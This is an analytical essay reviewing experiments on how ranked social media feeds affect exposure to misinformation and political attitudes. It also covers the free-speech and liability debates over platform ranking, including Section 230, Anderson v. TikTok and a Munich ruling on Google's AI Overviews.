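An audit can show which posts a ranked feed favours, but not how a different feed would change what users believe. Researchers have tested this by randomly assigning people to different feeds and comparing the groups. The best-known of these experiments, run during the 2020 American election, poses the most difficulty for critics of ranked feeds. Facebook and Instagram users assigned to a chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

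### A chronological feed during the 2020 election

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment the researchers ran in partnership with Meta. They recruited 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users through invitations at the top of people's feeds in August 2020. For three months from 24 September, one group on each platform kept the ranked feed while the other saw the newest posts first.

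Iyer (2023) writes in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that Facebook's chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds. A source counted as untrustworthy if it had two or more reports against it. The share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Facebook's ranking had therefore favoured uncivil posts while holding back untrustworthy sources.

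People saw more material from untrustworthy sources in the chronological feed, the opposite of what a simple case against ranked feeds would predict. But the experiment didn't isolate the effect of ranking by predicted engagement. Facebook also demoted material that fact-checkers had marked as false, and a chronological feed removes those demotions too. Nobody tested a feed ranked by engagement alone, which might have shown people more untrustworthy material than either feed in the experiment, or less.

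Over three months, the chronological feed had no detectable effect on how far apart people were on policy, how much they disliked the other party, what they knew about politics or whether they said they had voted.

People given the chronological feed also spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and some of them spent more on TikTok and YouTube, which also rank videos by predicted engagement. On Facebook, they still saw posts that friends had found in the ranked feed and shared, so the experiment reduced their exposure to ranking but did not end it. Guess and colleagues also suggested that three months might be too short to change political attitudes.

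Two other experiments from the same project changed Facebook feeds. In one, researchers removed reshared posts. Participants saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but their beliefs about factual claims didn't detectably change. Within the sample, they also knew less about the news, presumably because reshares had brought them accurate stories too. In the other, researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. This reduced exposure to misinformation but had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. David Lazer, who worked on the project, said in Fortune (2023) that Facebook's algorithms make it easier for users to follow their existing inclinations.

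### Facebook's emergency measures

For part of the three-month experiment in 2020, the ranked feed differed from Facebook's usual one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes.

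Several days after the 2020 US election, Facebook changed its feed ranking to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality", an internal score based on a publisher's record. The score usually played only a minor role, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook reveals algorithm changes that prioritize 'authoritative' news outlets* (2020). After the change, traffic rose for CNN, NPR and The New York Times, and fell for the right-wing site Breitbart and the left-wing page Occupy Democrats.

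Some employees asked at a company meeting whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Managers said the measures were never meant to be permanent, and Facebook reversed the change in December. Deccan Herald's *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources* quotes a spokesman who said the company was still making sure people saw "authoritative and informative news".

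For those few weeks, a publisher with a poor record could lose reach even if its readers never noticed its name or heard about its errors. This penalty partly substituted for the editorial reputation check, but it depended on Facebook's score rather than readers' judgment, and Facebook could withdraw it at any time.

Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of the emergency measures using a separate Meta dataset on links to more than a thousand news sources. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than at other times in the surrounding year. They classified sources using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that assesses outlets' factual reporting, and got similar results with NewsGuard's scores. The share stayed low for months after Facebook had removed the extra weight for publisher quality, so the extra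 weight probably didn't cause the whole fall. The public doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes began and ended, or what each one did.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the experiment, the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, which is the same gap as the two-thirds increase measured from the other side. If the chronological feed's share is 100, the ranked feed's share is 59. Suppose the emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24% for the entire experiment. Without them, it would have been

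59 / 0.76 = 78,

which is still 22% below the chronological feed. Since the measures overlapped with only a little more than half of the experiment, the correction should be smaller than this.

The calculation mixes two definitions of untrustworthy, one based on reports against particular accounts and the other on ratings of outlets. The 24% figure may also understate the effect of the emergency measures if publishers were producing more election falsehoods than usual at the time. Still, the measures seem more likely to have exaggerated the ranked feed's advantage than to have created it. Bagchi and colleagues say only that the measures may account for a considerable portion of it.

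*Science*, which had published the experiment, printed the criticism alongside its own editorial. The editors wrote that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta replied that it had been open about the measures. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* also quotes Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, who said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much.

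Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, that their paper had warned about changes to the ranking, and that their overall conclusions stood. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it makes the result less useful for judging ranked feeds in general. Bagchi and colleagues agree that ranking can limit misinformation, but they doubt that Facebook's ranking does so outside emergencies.

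### Switching X's feed on and off

Everyone on Facebook in 2020 had been using a ranked feed for years, so researchers could only test the effect of removing it. On X, researchers could also test the effect of switching people to one. In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and about a quarter of the users Gauthier and colleagues recruited had chosen the chronological feed.

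The researchers worked without X's cooperation. They found active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey. Some also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds.

| Type of account | Share of posts, chronological feed | Share of posts, ranked feed |
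|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Official and other accounts | 9.3% | 9.8% |

After adjusting for differences between users and between the two surveys, Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed contained 58.1% fewer posts from news organisations and 27.4% more from political activists. Conservative posts were 19.9% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts 3.1% more common. But the share of posts from news outlets fell by more than half for both conservative outlets (from 3.2% to 1.3%) and liberal ones (from 8.5% to 3.7%).

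This is much closer than the Facebook result to what the reputation argument predicts. People had chosen to follow these news organisations, and the ranked feed gave most of the space to other accounts. As in any comparison with a chronological feed, part of the drop may come from how often news organisations post. The researchers also sorted accounts by type, not reliability, so the news category can include careless sites, and the activist category can include people who post accurate information.

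The table below shows, in percentage points, how changing people's feeds affected their views and the accounts they followed. The first column covers 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and the second covers 3,759 who had been using the ranked one. Each column compares people whose feed was changed with people who kept the same feed.

| Outcome | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
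|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the ranked feed on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. A small sample can't explain the lack of significant effects from switching it off, because that part of the experiment had three times as many participants. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

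Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed people posts from conservative activists they hadn't been following, and some people started to follow them. Those activists' posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had used the ranked feed for seven weeks contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched.

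People who had used the ranked feed for years had presumably followed accounts because of it long before the experiment. When they switched to the chronological feed, they kept following those accounts and seeing their posts, so the switch didn't undo the ranked feed's earlier influence on what they saw.

Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who accept the ranked one, which was X's default. Chronological-feed users were slightly older and more likely to have a college degree. The researchers found similar results after reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics, but couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control.

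If the explanation is right, it also changes how to interpret the 2020 experiment. Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people lose a ranked feed, and the half of the X experiment that tested this found no effect. But X in 2023 and Facebook in 2020 had different owners, ranking systems and users, so the X result can't show that Facebook's ranking had ever changed anyone's views.

The X experiment also measured opinions, not errors, so someone who thinks less of Zelensky after seven weeks may have read false claims about him or accurate criticism. The clearest finding for news organisations is that people became no less likely to follow them, although the outlets took up less than half as much of the ranked feed.

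In another experiment on X, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down in the ranked feed. This did change how people felt about the other party. Joshua Tucker and Jenny Allen responded to the experiment in Science, and NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics introduces their response in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025). Changing a feed can therefore affect political feelings, at least when researchers choose the posts most likely to provoke them.

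### Random posts in India

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested a more drastic change on a TikTok-like Indian platform with about 200 million users. The platform, which Kalra calls TipTop to protect its identity, replaced its personalised ranking with randomly chosen posts for 2 million users and kept the usual feed for another 6 million. The users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but didn't know they were in one, so the experiment wasn't limited to volunteers.

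The change lasted from February to the end of 2023. Kalra analysed 231,814 active users with Hindi feeds and measured their exposure to "toxic" posts using Google's Perspective software, which estimates how likely a comment is to make someone leave a discussion. Much of the political material the software flagged attacked India's Muslim minority.

In the first month, people with random feeds spent 35% less time on the platform, or about two and a half hours less out of seven. They saw 27% fewer toxic posts, down from about 19 a month, and 14% fewer posts overall. If toxic posts had made up the same share of posts as before, the number people saw would still have fallen by 14%, so roughly half of the reduction came from people using the platform less.

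The averages combine two opposite changes. Users who had seen the largest number of toxic posts saw 49% fewer of them, while those who had seen the fewest went from about 10 a month to 13. Random selection gives everybody the average mixture of posts, including people whose personalised feeds had been protecting them from abuse.

People's tastes seem to have changed little. When users with random feeds saw a toxic post, they were 18% more likely to share it than users with the normal feed. Those who had been most interested in such posts cut their use of TipTop the most and reported spending more time on other platforms. In later surveys, the political attitudes of the two groups were indistinguishable, and Kalra could rule out differences as small as five percentage points. This experiment also took a ranked feed away, so it does not show whether the feed had influenced people when they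 first joined.

The experiment provides little evidence about publishers' reputations, because influencers make most of TipTop's posts, the most popular subjects are greetings and religion, and a toxic post needn't be false. It does show why a platform might resist giving up ranking. Kalra estimates that TipTop lost one rupee of advertising income for every 2.5 fewer toxic posts shown to an average user. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they hid toxic posts without otherwise changing the ranking.

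### Removing untrustworthy sources

Reordering a whole feed changes many things at once. Another experiment from Meta's 2020 project targeted untrustworthy sources directly, by removing their posts from the feeds of about half of nearly 16,000 volunteers on Facebook and Instagram. It ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, the same dates as the test of the chronological feed. The team, led by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin of the University of California, Berkeley, published the results in Science Advances in July 2026.

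A source counted as untrustworthy if Meta had given it at least two "strikes" for posts that fact-checkers rated as misinformation. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), the removal reduced exposure to these sources by about 70%, though that figure seems to apply only to the feeds the researchers changed. Facebook users saw an average of 2.6 such posts a day instead of 5.6, and Instagram users saw 10.6 instead of 22.9. Both drops are only about 54%, perhaps because people also saw the sources elsewhere on the platforms.

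On each platform, the researchers tested ten outcomes, including political polarisation, trust in the media, whether people believed false claims and how well they could tell these from true ones. They found no statistically significant effect on any of the ten. They also found none among the people who had seen the most content from untrustworthy sources, although the estimates for this group were less precise.

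Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw across 231 million American Facebook accounts, and 0.1% on Instagram. On Facebook, 23% of users accounted for about 80% of all exposure to these sources. Untrustworthy sources supplied at least 14% of what the top 2.5% of users saw.

Most of this exposure came from sources that users had chosen to follow, rather than from recommendations or reshares. That counts against the idea that ranking was showing unreliable publishers to people who hadn't asked for them. But users may not have known that these publishers were unreliable, since Facebook users are poor judges of the reliability of the news pages they follow. González-Bailón and Lazer (2023) note in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* that Facebook has added posts chosen purely by algorithm since 2020, so followed accounts may now supply less of the total.

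Misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calls the experiment good science in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), but warns against reading too much into it. A source counted as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had caught it twice, and Meta's partners published only about 300 American fact-checks in January 2020. Software applied their verdicts to many similar posts, but anything it missed counted as trustworthy. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers caught.

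The experiment also removed only about three of the roughly 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. The emergency measures had already reduced untrustworthy material in everyone's feed for part of the time, so the two groups differed less than they might have in an ordinary year. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, though the company couldn't block publication and the academics had the final say over the text.

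An effect confined to the heaviest users would be especially hard to find. Suppose the removal stopped one in twenty of the top 2.5% from believing a particular false claim and had no effect on anyone else. Averaged over all users, the effect would be 0.125 percentage points, far too small for this experiment to detect. If the 16,000 volunteers mirrored the population, about 400 would be in the top 2.5%, or 200 in each group. A difference of five percentage points between groups that small could easily arise by chance. Across all American Facebook accounts, the same effect would keep nearly 290,000 people from believing the claim. Nothing in the data suggests that such an effect exists, but the experiment couldn't rule it out.

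No one can repeat the experiment in the United States, because Meta has ended the fact-checking programme that produced the strikes. The researchers say their results give little guidance on the effects of ending the programme, and that exposure to such material could increase considerably.

### Whether heavy users believe more falsehoods

If social media had a large effect on what people believe, that effect might also appear in studies that don't change people's feeds. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) reports two such studies, one about the 2020 election and one about the COVID-19 pandemic. In each, a large group of Americans answered repeated surveys and let researchers track what they did online.

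Repeated surveys let researchers compare people with themselves over time. Someone who spends her evenings on YouTube may differ in many ways from someone who never uses it, and those differences could explain why one of them believes more false claims. But if her own use rises between two surveys, most of her other characteristics stay the same. Garrett's analysis separated changes within each person from differences between people.

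Greater use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram wasn't associated with a statistically significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This agrees with the removal experiment, which assigned people at random but changed only a small part of what they saw. Garrett measured ordinary use but couldn't rule out that something else changed along with it. For example, a growing interest in politics could have made people both use Facebook more and follow the news more carefully.

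Garrett's results concern how much people use social media, not how platforms rank posts, but they make it harder to argue that ranked feeds had left their regular users badly misinformed about the election or the pandemic. They don't measure publishers' incentives. Few readers may believe a newspaper's mistakes, because they distrust what they see online or hear the correct version from somebody else. The newspaper could still check less carefully if the feed weakens the penalty for error.

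### What short experiments on individuals cannot detect

All the experiments described here changed the feeds of individual users, and none lasted longer than a year. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that such experiments are poorly suited to measuring effects on a whole society.

Switching off a ranked feed may not reverse the effects it has already had. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped for a week, they would speak the language as well as before, whether the app had taught them a lot or nothing. The same could be true of somebody who has used a ranked feed for ten years, so finding no change after switching it off fits a large past effect and no effect equally well. Gauthier and colleagues got round this problem by also switching the ranked feed on.

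People in an experiment also remain connected to everyone outside it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to a power grid. If engineers raise demand at a few substations, the rest of the grid supplies the extra power, but the same increase everywhere would cause a blackout.

In Kalra's experiment, users' connections mattered less because people on TipTop rarely follow one another. Only 1% of users got random posts, so creators had no reason to change what they made. That makes the effect on users easier to measure, but it also kept the experiment from detecting any change in the supply of posts. If publishers learn from what a ranked feed rewards, the resulting posts go to both groups of users.

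Shared agendas cause a similar difficulty. Suppose a false story about a mayor spreads through ranked feeds, and local television then reports it. Researchers find that 32% of people with a ranked feed believe the story, compared with 30% of those with a chronological feed, and conclude that the ranked feed added two points. The experiment would produce the same numbers in three cases where the full effect could be very different. If television picked up the story only because it was popular online, and just 10% would otherwise have believed it, the full effect is 22 points. If television would have covered it anyway, two points is about right. If the coverage debunked a rumour already going round the town, the ranked feed may have left fewer people believing it than before.

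The gap in the evidence could therefore hide benefits as well as harms. Experiments on individuals would have missed any damage that ranked feeds did to public knowledge through publishers or television, but anyone who claims such damage still needs evidence that it happened.

Some economists have studied whole communities by comparing places where internet access or social media use grew at different times for unrelated reasons. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the results as fairly consistent and concerning, with social media increasing hate crimes, lowering trust, or increasing polarisation and support for populists. These comparisons can capture effects that spread from one person to another. But they test the arrival of the internet or social media as a whole, so they can't separate the effects of ranking posts from the effects of being able to publish to anyone or organise a group.

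Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend assigning whole clusters of connected users to different feeds, running longer experiments, and testing specific new designs instead of only removing features. Even a large cluster would probably contain too few of a national newspaper's readers to affect its headlines. A platform-wide change, such as Facebook's later demotion of news, does reach publishers, but it leaves no users on the old feed for comparison.

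## Freedom of expression and the case against restoring gatekeepers

If ranked feeds make publishers more careless, one response is to put editors, or people like them, back in charge of what reaches a large audience. Many people think that would be worse than the problem, partly because of what editors used to keep out.

### Speakers who never got past an editor

In *Cheap Speech and What It Will Do*, Eugene Volokh (1995), a law professor at UCLA, looked forward to the gatekeepers' decline. He started from the fact that the rich find it easier to speak than the poor. Publishers took on a work only if they expected its sales to cover its costs, and distributors were reluctant to give scarce shelf space to something few people wanted. Suppose a pamphlet on a rare disease cost $20,000 to print and distribute, and 2,000 people scattered across the country would each have paid $5 for it. No commercial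 publisher would have published it, however accurate it was.

Publishers also turned down work they disagreed with, and pressure groups persuaded them to drop other work. Volokh saw this as private regulation of speech in a country whose government mostly left speech alone. He expected computer networks to let poorer speakers publish, give readers more variety and take control away from the companies between speakers and readers.

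Competing newspapers can also make the same mistake. Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, leading American newspapers gave prominent coverage to claims that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. In May 2004 The New York Times acknowledged that some of its coverage had not been as rigorous as it should have been. It had relied on Iraqi exiles who wanted Saddam overthrown, and had sometimes buried articles that cast doubt on its earlier ones. That August, The Washington Post reported that it had often put sceptical stories on inside pages. Reporters at Knight Ridder, a chain of regional newspapers, questioned the evidence, but the chain had no newspaper in Washington or New York.

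In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, rivals expose false reports, but they can do that only if they have independent information. On Iraq, many news outlets were talking to the same officials and exiles. The Times admitted flaws in its coverage more than a year after the war began.

People who can publish without an editor's approval sometimes supply facts that the press lacks. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police announced that a man had died after a "medical incident" during an arrest. Their statement didn't mention that an officer, Derek Chauvin, had knelt on George Floyd's neck for about nine minutes. Early news reports had little other information. But Darnella Frazier, a 17-year-old passer-by, had filmed the arrest, and she posted her video on Facebook that night. A jury convicted Chauvin of murder the following year.

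The best reply to Volokh is that people like Frazier need a place to post, not a feed ranked by predicted engagement. A platform could let everyone publish but choose what to recommend on some other basis. Laufer and Nissenbaum add that being able to publish doesn't guarantee readers, and that a few companies now do most of the selecting. A later essay on Volokh's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, calls private platforms "the same sorts of oligarchic intermediaries" that many people had hoped to bypass.

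The reply doesn't refute the argument, because people also have to find an unknown speaker. A feed limited to followed accounts would have shown Frazier's video to her friends, and it would have reached others only if those friends shared it. Ranking can get a video to strangers in fewer steps, though nobody has measured how much it helped hers.

Legal scholars disagree more about whether the result is good than about whether Volokh's prediction came true. Magarian (2021), in *How Cheap Speech Underserves and Overheats Democracy*, accepts that most Americans can now make their ideas widely available. Hasen, in *Speech in America is fast, cheap and out of control*, thinks this has badly harmed democracy. Volokh noted in 1995 that the old system gave extremists little access to the public. The same barriers also kept out material such as a pamphlet on a rare disease.

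### Nobody to trust with the ratings

An editor who waited for the police would have avoided an error in Southport, where they corrected a false name, but would have made one in Minneapolis, where the police themselves issued a misleading account. Anyone who rates the truth of new posts faces the same difficulty, because official sources are often the quickest way to check a claim but are sometimes unreliable.

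Platforms have made such mistakes. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, and it stopped that May as investigations into the virus's origin continued. Nobody has proved the claim, but Facebook had treated it as false when scientists couldn't yet say whether it was. Laufer and Nissenbaum mention another kind of error, in which Facebook and other platforms removed photographs that documented war crimes.

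Even a fairly accurate rating system can demote more true posts than false ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts are false, and the system demotes 90% of the false posts and 5% of the true ones. That is 180 false posts and 490 true ones, so 73% of the demoted posts are true. If the system demoted only 1% of true posts, the share would still be 35%.

Rating outlets instead of posts avoids judging each new claim, but it favours established outlets. In 2002 any sensible rater would have put The New York Times near the top, including for its reporting on Iraq, some of which turned out to be wrong. A cautious platform may give a new outlet a low score until it builds a record, which is hard to do without an audience.

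Governments can also misuse a system for suppressing posts. Daphne Keller, a lawyer at Google until 2015, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* that Ecuador's government sent American platforms false copyright complaints to get them to remove critical news reports and videos of police brutality. The platforms had a legal reason to comply quickly and little reason to investigate.

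Supporters of accuracy ratings can reply that every ranked feed already rates posts, so leaving out accuracy doesn't make it neutral. X gives a post half a point for a like and 20 for a copied link, and each of those weights helps some publishers and hurts others. A platform can also limit the damage from bad accuracy ratings by using several independent raters, publishing the reasons and letting authors appeal. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate outlets much as fact-checkers do, and Community Notes requires agreement between people who usually disagree.

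These safeguards work better against bias than against ignorance. A balanced group of Americans in early 2003 might well have rated the claims about Iraqi weapons as true. The case against gatekeepers is therefore stronger for rating new and disputed claims than for demoting a site that has repeatedly invented stories.

### Readers' right to choose

Adults can decide for themselves what to read, even if it is false. The Supreme Court protected that choice in Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965). It struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it, even though anyone who wanted the material could still get it.

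The evidence on feeds gives this argument some support. In 2020, most of what Facebook users saw from untrustworthy sources came from accounts they had chosen to follow. When researchers removed much of this material, they found no measurable effect on people's beliefs. Someone may also follow an unreliable site to find out what her neighbours are reading, or because she finds it funny. If a platform hides the site's posts from her, it overrides her choice without showing that this benefits her.

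Engagement is poor evidence of what people have chosen, because they can keep engaging with things they would rather avoid. Most participants in Braghieri and colleagues' experiment wanted more reliable news than they were getting, and many misjudged the pages they followed. Respecting their choices would mean giving them better information and an easy way to act on it.

Some people will see a site's poor rating and continue to follow it. The argument from choice applies fully to them, and demoting the site in their feeds for their own sake is hard to justify. The argument is much weaker for posts from accounts they never followed, because somebody else chose those posts. It also does not address harm to others, such as the worshippers at the Southport mosque, who bore the consequences of what other people read.

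### Ranking as editorial judgment

A newspaper has a constitutional right to choose what it prints. In Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers publish replies from candidates they had criticised. Social media companies argue that a feed deserves the same protection, because they too select and order other people's words.

In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the US Supreme Court largely accepted the comparison between platforms and newspaper editors. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own content standards to a main feed, and that a state may not override those choices just to get the balance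 of views the state prefers. A law that told Facebook to favour accurate newspapers would probably face the same objection.

Critics can reply that predicting clicks isn't an editorial judgment. Mr. Gates judged, sometimes badly, what deserved space in the newspaper, whereas a ranking model predicts clicks without assessing whether a story about the council budget deserves space. The majority in Moody left this question open, expressly setting aside feeds that respond only to users' behavior and have no content standards of their own. AEI's *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* also stresses that the ruling was narrow, since it dealt with states that force platforms to carry content.

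Most real feeds combine the platform's own choices with a model's predictions about users. X now leaves much more of the ranking to a model trained on users' behaviour, which might weaken its claim that the feed is expression. Yet X still decides that a predicted report should lower a post's score by 234 points, and it filters out gore. Those choices reflect a view of what kind of place X should be, so a court would have to decide how much they determine the final order of posts.

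### Does a right to speak include a right to reach?

Renée DiResta, who worked with Keller at Stanford, summarized the usual reply to all these arguments as "Free speech is not the same as free reach." People may have a right to post without having a right to an audience of strangers.

Cobbe and Singh, in *Regulating Recommending*, base a proposal on this distinction. A conspiracy theory video that hardly anyone watches isn't a public problem, but it can become one when a platform recommends it to millions of people and surrounds it with similar videos. They would therefore regulate what platforms recommend and leave most of what users post alone. They don't count a chronological feed of followed accounts as recommending. Under such a rule, the man who shared the false name in Southport could still have posted it, but X might have had to answer for showing it under "Trending in the UK".

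Keller accepts the distinction between speech and reach for companies but rejects it for governments. A platform may host a post without recommending it, but the American government, with narrow exceptions, may not restrict either speech or reach. In United States v. Playboy, which concerned limits on access to a pornographic cable channel, the Supreme Court wrote that laws burdening speech because of its content "must satisfy the same rigorous scrutiny" as laws banning it. The Court also ruled against Cincinnati for keeping advertising leaflets out of well-placed newsracks, even though the publishers could have handed them out elsewhere.

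A Facebook programme that Keller describes illustrates why courts treat reach this way. Demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false cut the posts' views by 80% on average. At that rate, an article that would have had 10,000 readers would get 2,000. If a government ordered such a demotion, it would take away most of the author's audience even though the article stayed online.

Keller also expects platforms to demote too much if the law makes them liable for recommending illegal posts. The Supreme Court saw this problem in Smith v. California, where it reasoned that a bookseller who can go to prison for any obscene book in his shop will stop stocking books he hasn't checked, including lawful ones. A platform would likewise demote posts it hadn't checked, and users would find this hard to notice because a demoted post stays online.

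*Amplified Speech*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, argues instead that reaching a large audience deserves its own constitutional rules, because it serves speakers and listeners differently from the freedom to choose one's words. The article concedes that constitutional doctrine barely addresses amplification, so it is proposing a change in the law. Under current law, Keller has the stronger argument about rules that single out false or harmful posts.

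Her objection does not rule out laws that apply regardless of a post's content. She thinks privacy and competition law are the most promising, and also discusses a "circuit breaker", a numerical limit on how fast any post can spread. Such a limit would have given the Southport police time to respond, but it would also have slowed the spread of Frazier's video.

### Why a newspaper is easier to sue

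An American newspaper can be liable for a letter it prints as well as for its own reporting. Suppose a reader's letter falsely accuses a local builder of stealing from customers. If the newspaper prints it, the builder can sue both the newspaper and the reader. If the reader posts the same words on Facebook or in the comments on the newspaper's website, the builder can sue only the reader.

The difference comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which an online service doesn't count as the publisher of information someone else supplied. The rule protects newspapers' websites as well as social networks, but only for content that other people supply.

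Congress passed Section 230 in response to two New York court decisions. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe much like a bookshop, because it didn't review what people posted. In 1995 another court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as a publisher, because it did remove some posts. A company that moderated posts therefore took on more legal risk than one that didn't, and Section 230 removed that added risk.

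Publishers can face much greater liability than platforms for the same claims. In 2023 Fox News paid Dominion Voting Systems $787.5 million to settle a lawsuit over false claims that Dominion's machines had rigged the 2020 election. Users had spread the same claims on Facebook and Twitter, but Section 230 would have given those companies a strong defence.

Treating platforms like newspapers under libel law would do little to restore the editorial reputation check. Libel suits against newspapers rarely succeed, and Dominion had unusually good evidence in its suit against Fox, including internal messages in which people at Fox doubted the claims about Dominion. Most misinformation also gives nobody a reason to sue, because a false story about a vaccine, for example, damages no particular person's reputation. And if platforms were liable, Facebook couldn't tell whether a builder accused of theft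 was guilty, so its safest policy would be to delete every accusation against a named person, including the true ones.

Jack Balkin (2023), a constitutional lawyer at Yale, similarly thinks that changing free speech law would do little to repair the professions and institutions that produce knowledge. He expects that people will have to rebuild them over many years.

### When a recommendation is the platform's own speech

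Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after attempting a "blackout challenge". Her mother sued TikTok, alleging that its software had recommended the challenge to Nylah. A district judge dismissed the case in 2022. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* explains that he regarded algorithms as publishers' tools, protected by Section 230, and thought only Congress could decide whether that protection was wise.

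The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived the case in August 2024. Claims Journal's *TikTok Must Face Lawsuit Over 10-Year-Old Girl’s Death, Court Rules* (2024) reports that Judge Patty Shwartz relied on Moody and acknowledged that the ruling departed from earlier decisions. She reasoned that if ranking is the platform's own expression, then a recommendation isn't information from somebody else. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the court as calling the recommendations "TikTok's own expressive activity". The ruling let the claims proceed without deciding whether TikTok was responsible for the death.

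Platforms had won the argument that ranking is speech, and the Third Circuit relied on it to hold that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations. Techdirt's *The Third Circuit’s Section 230 Decision In Anderson v. TikTok* objects that a platform's decision to host a post is also protected expression. If protected expression always falls outside Section 230, hosting would lose its protection too, and little of the statute would be left. McBrien's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (2024) agrees with the result but not the reasoning. He would have asked only whether the alleged harm came from TikTok's own design.

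The appeals courts remain divided over whether Section 230 protects algorithmic recommendations. *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice* (2026) contrasts Anderson with Force v. Facebook, in which the Second Circuit applied Section 230 to algorithms. Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026) report that in April 2026 a Ninth Circuit judge in Doe v. Meta Platforms urged the full court to reconsider its decisions protecting recommendations. The Supreme Court avoided the question in an earlier case about Google's recommendations of ISIS videos, and as of May 2026 it had not resolved the split.

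Some lawsuits have made progress by attacking a platform's design. In March 2026, a California jury found against Meta and YouTube for designing platforms dangerous to young people. Meta later agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by several states, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). Both cases concerned harm to young users, so they offer little guidance on who is responsible for a false news story.

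If Anderson's reasoning prevailed, the builder might be able to sue a platform that recommended the false accusation against him. Platforms could respond by recommending fewer posts about named people, which would protect some innocent builders but also help some dishonest ones.

### Google's own words in Munich

In a clearer case, a company's software wrote the false claim. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich issued an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews. One of these summaries had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams under changing names (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*).

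PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) lists the court's three reasons: AI Overviews use original wording, they contain claims that appear in none of their sources, and victims would have no legal remedy if the court treated the summaries like search results. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google argued that people can look further and verify the answers, but the judges rejected this argument.

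Security Management (2026) reports that Google will appeal, so the ruling isn't final. It also reports that the court denied free-speech protection to the summaries because an algorithm produced them. The Third Circuit, by contrast, had treated an algorithm's output as the company's protected speech, and for that reason held that Section 230 didn't block the lawsuit before it.

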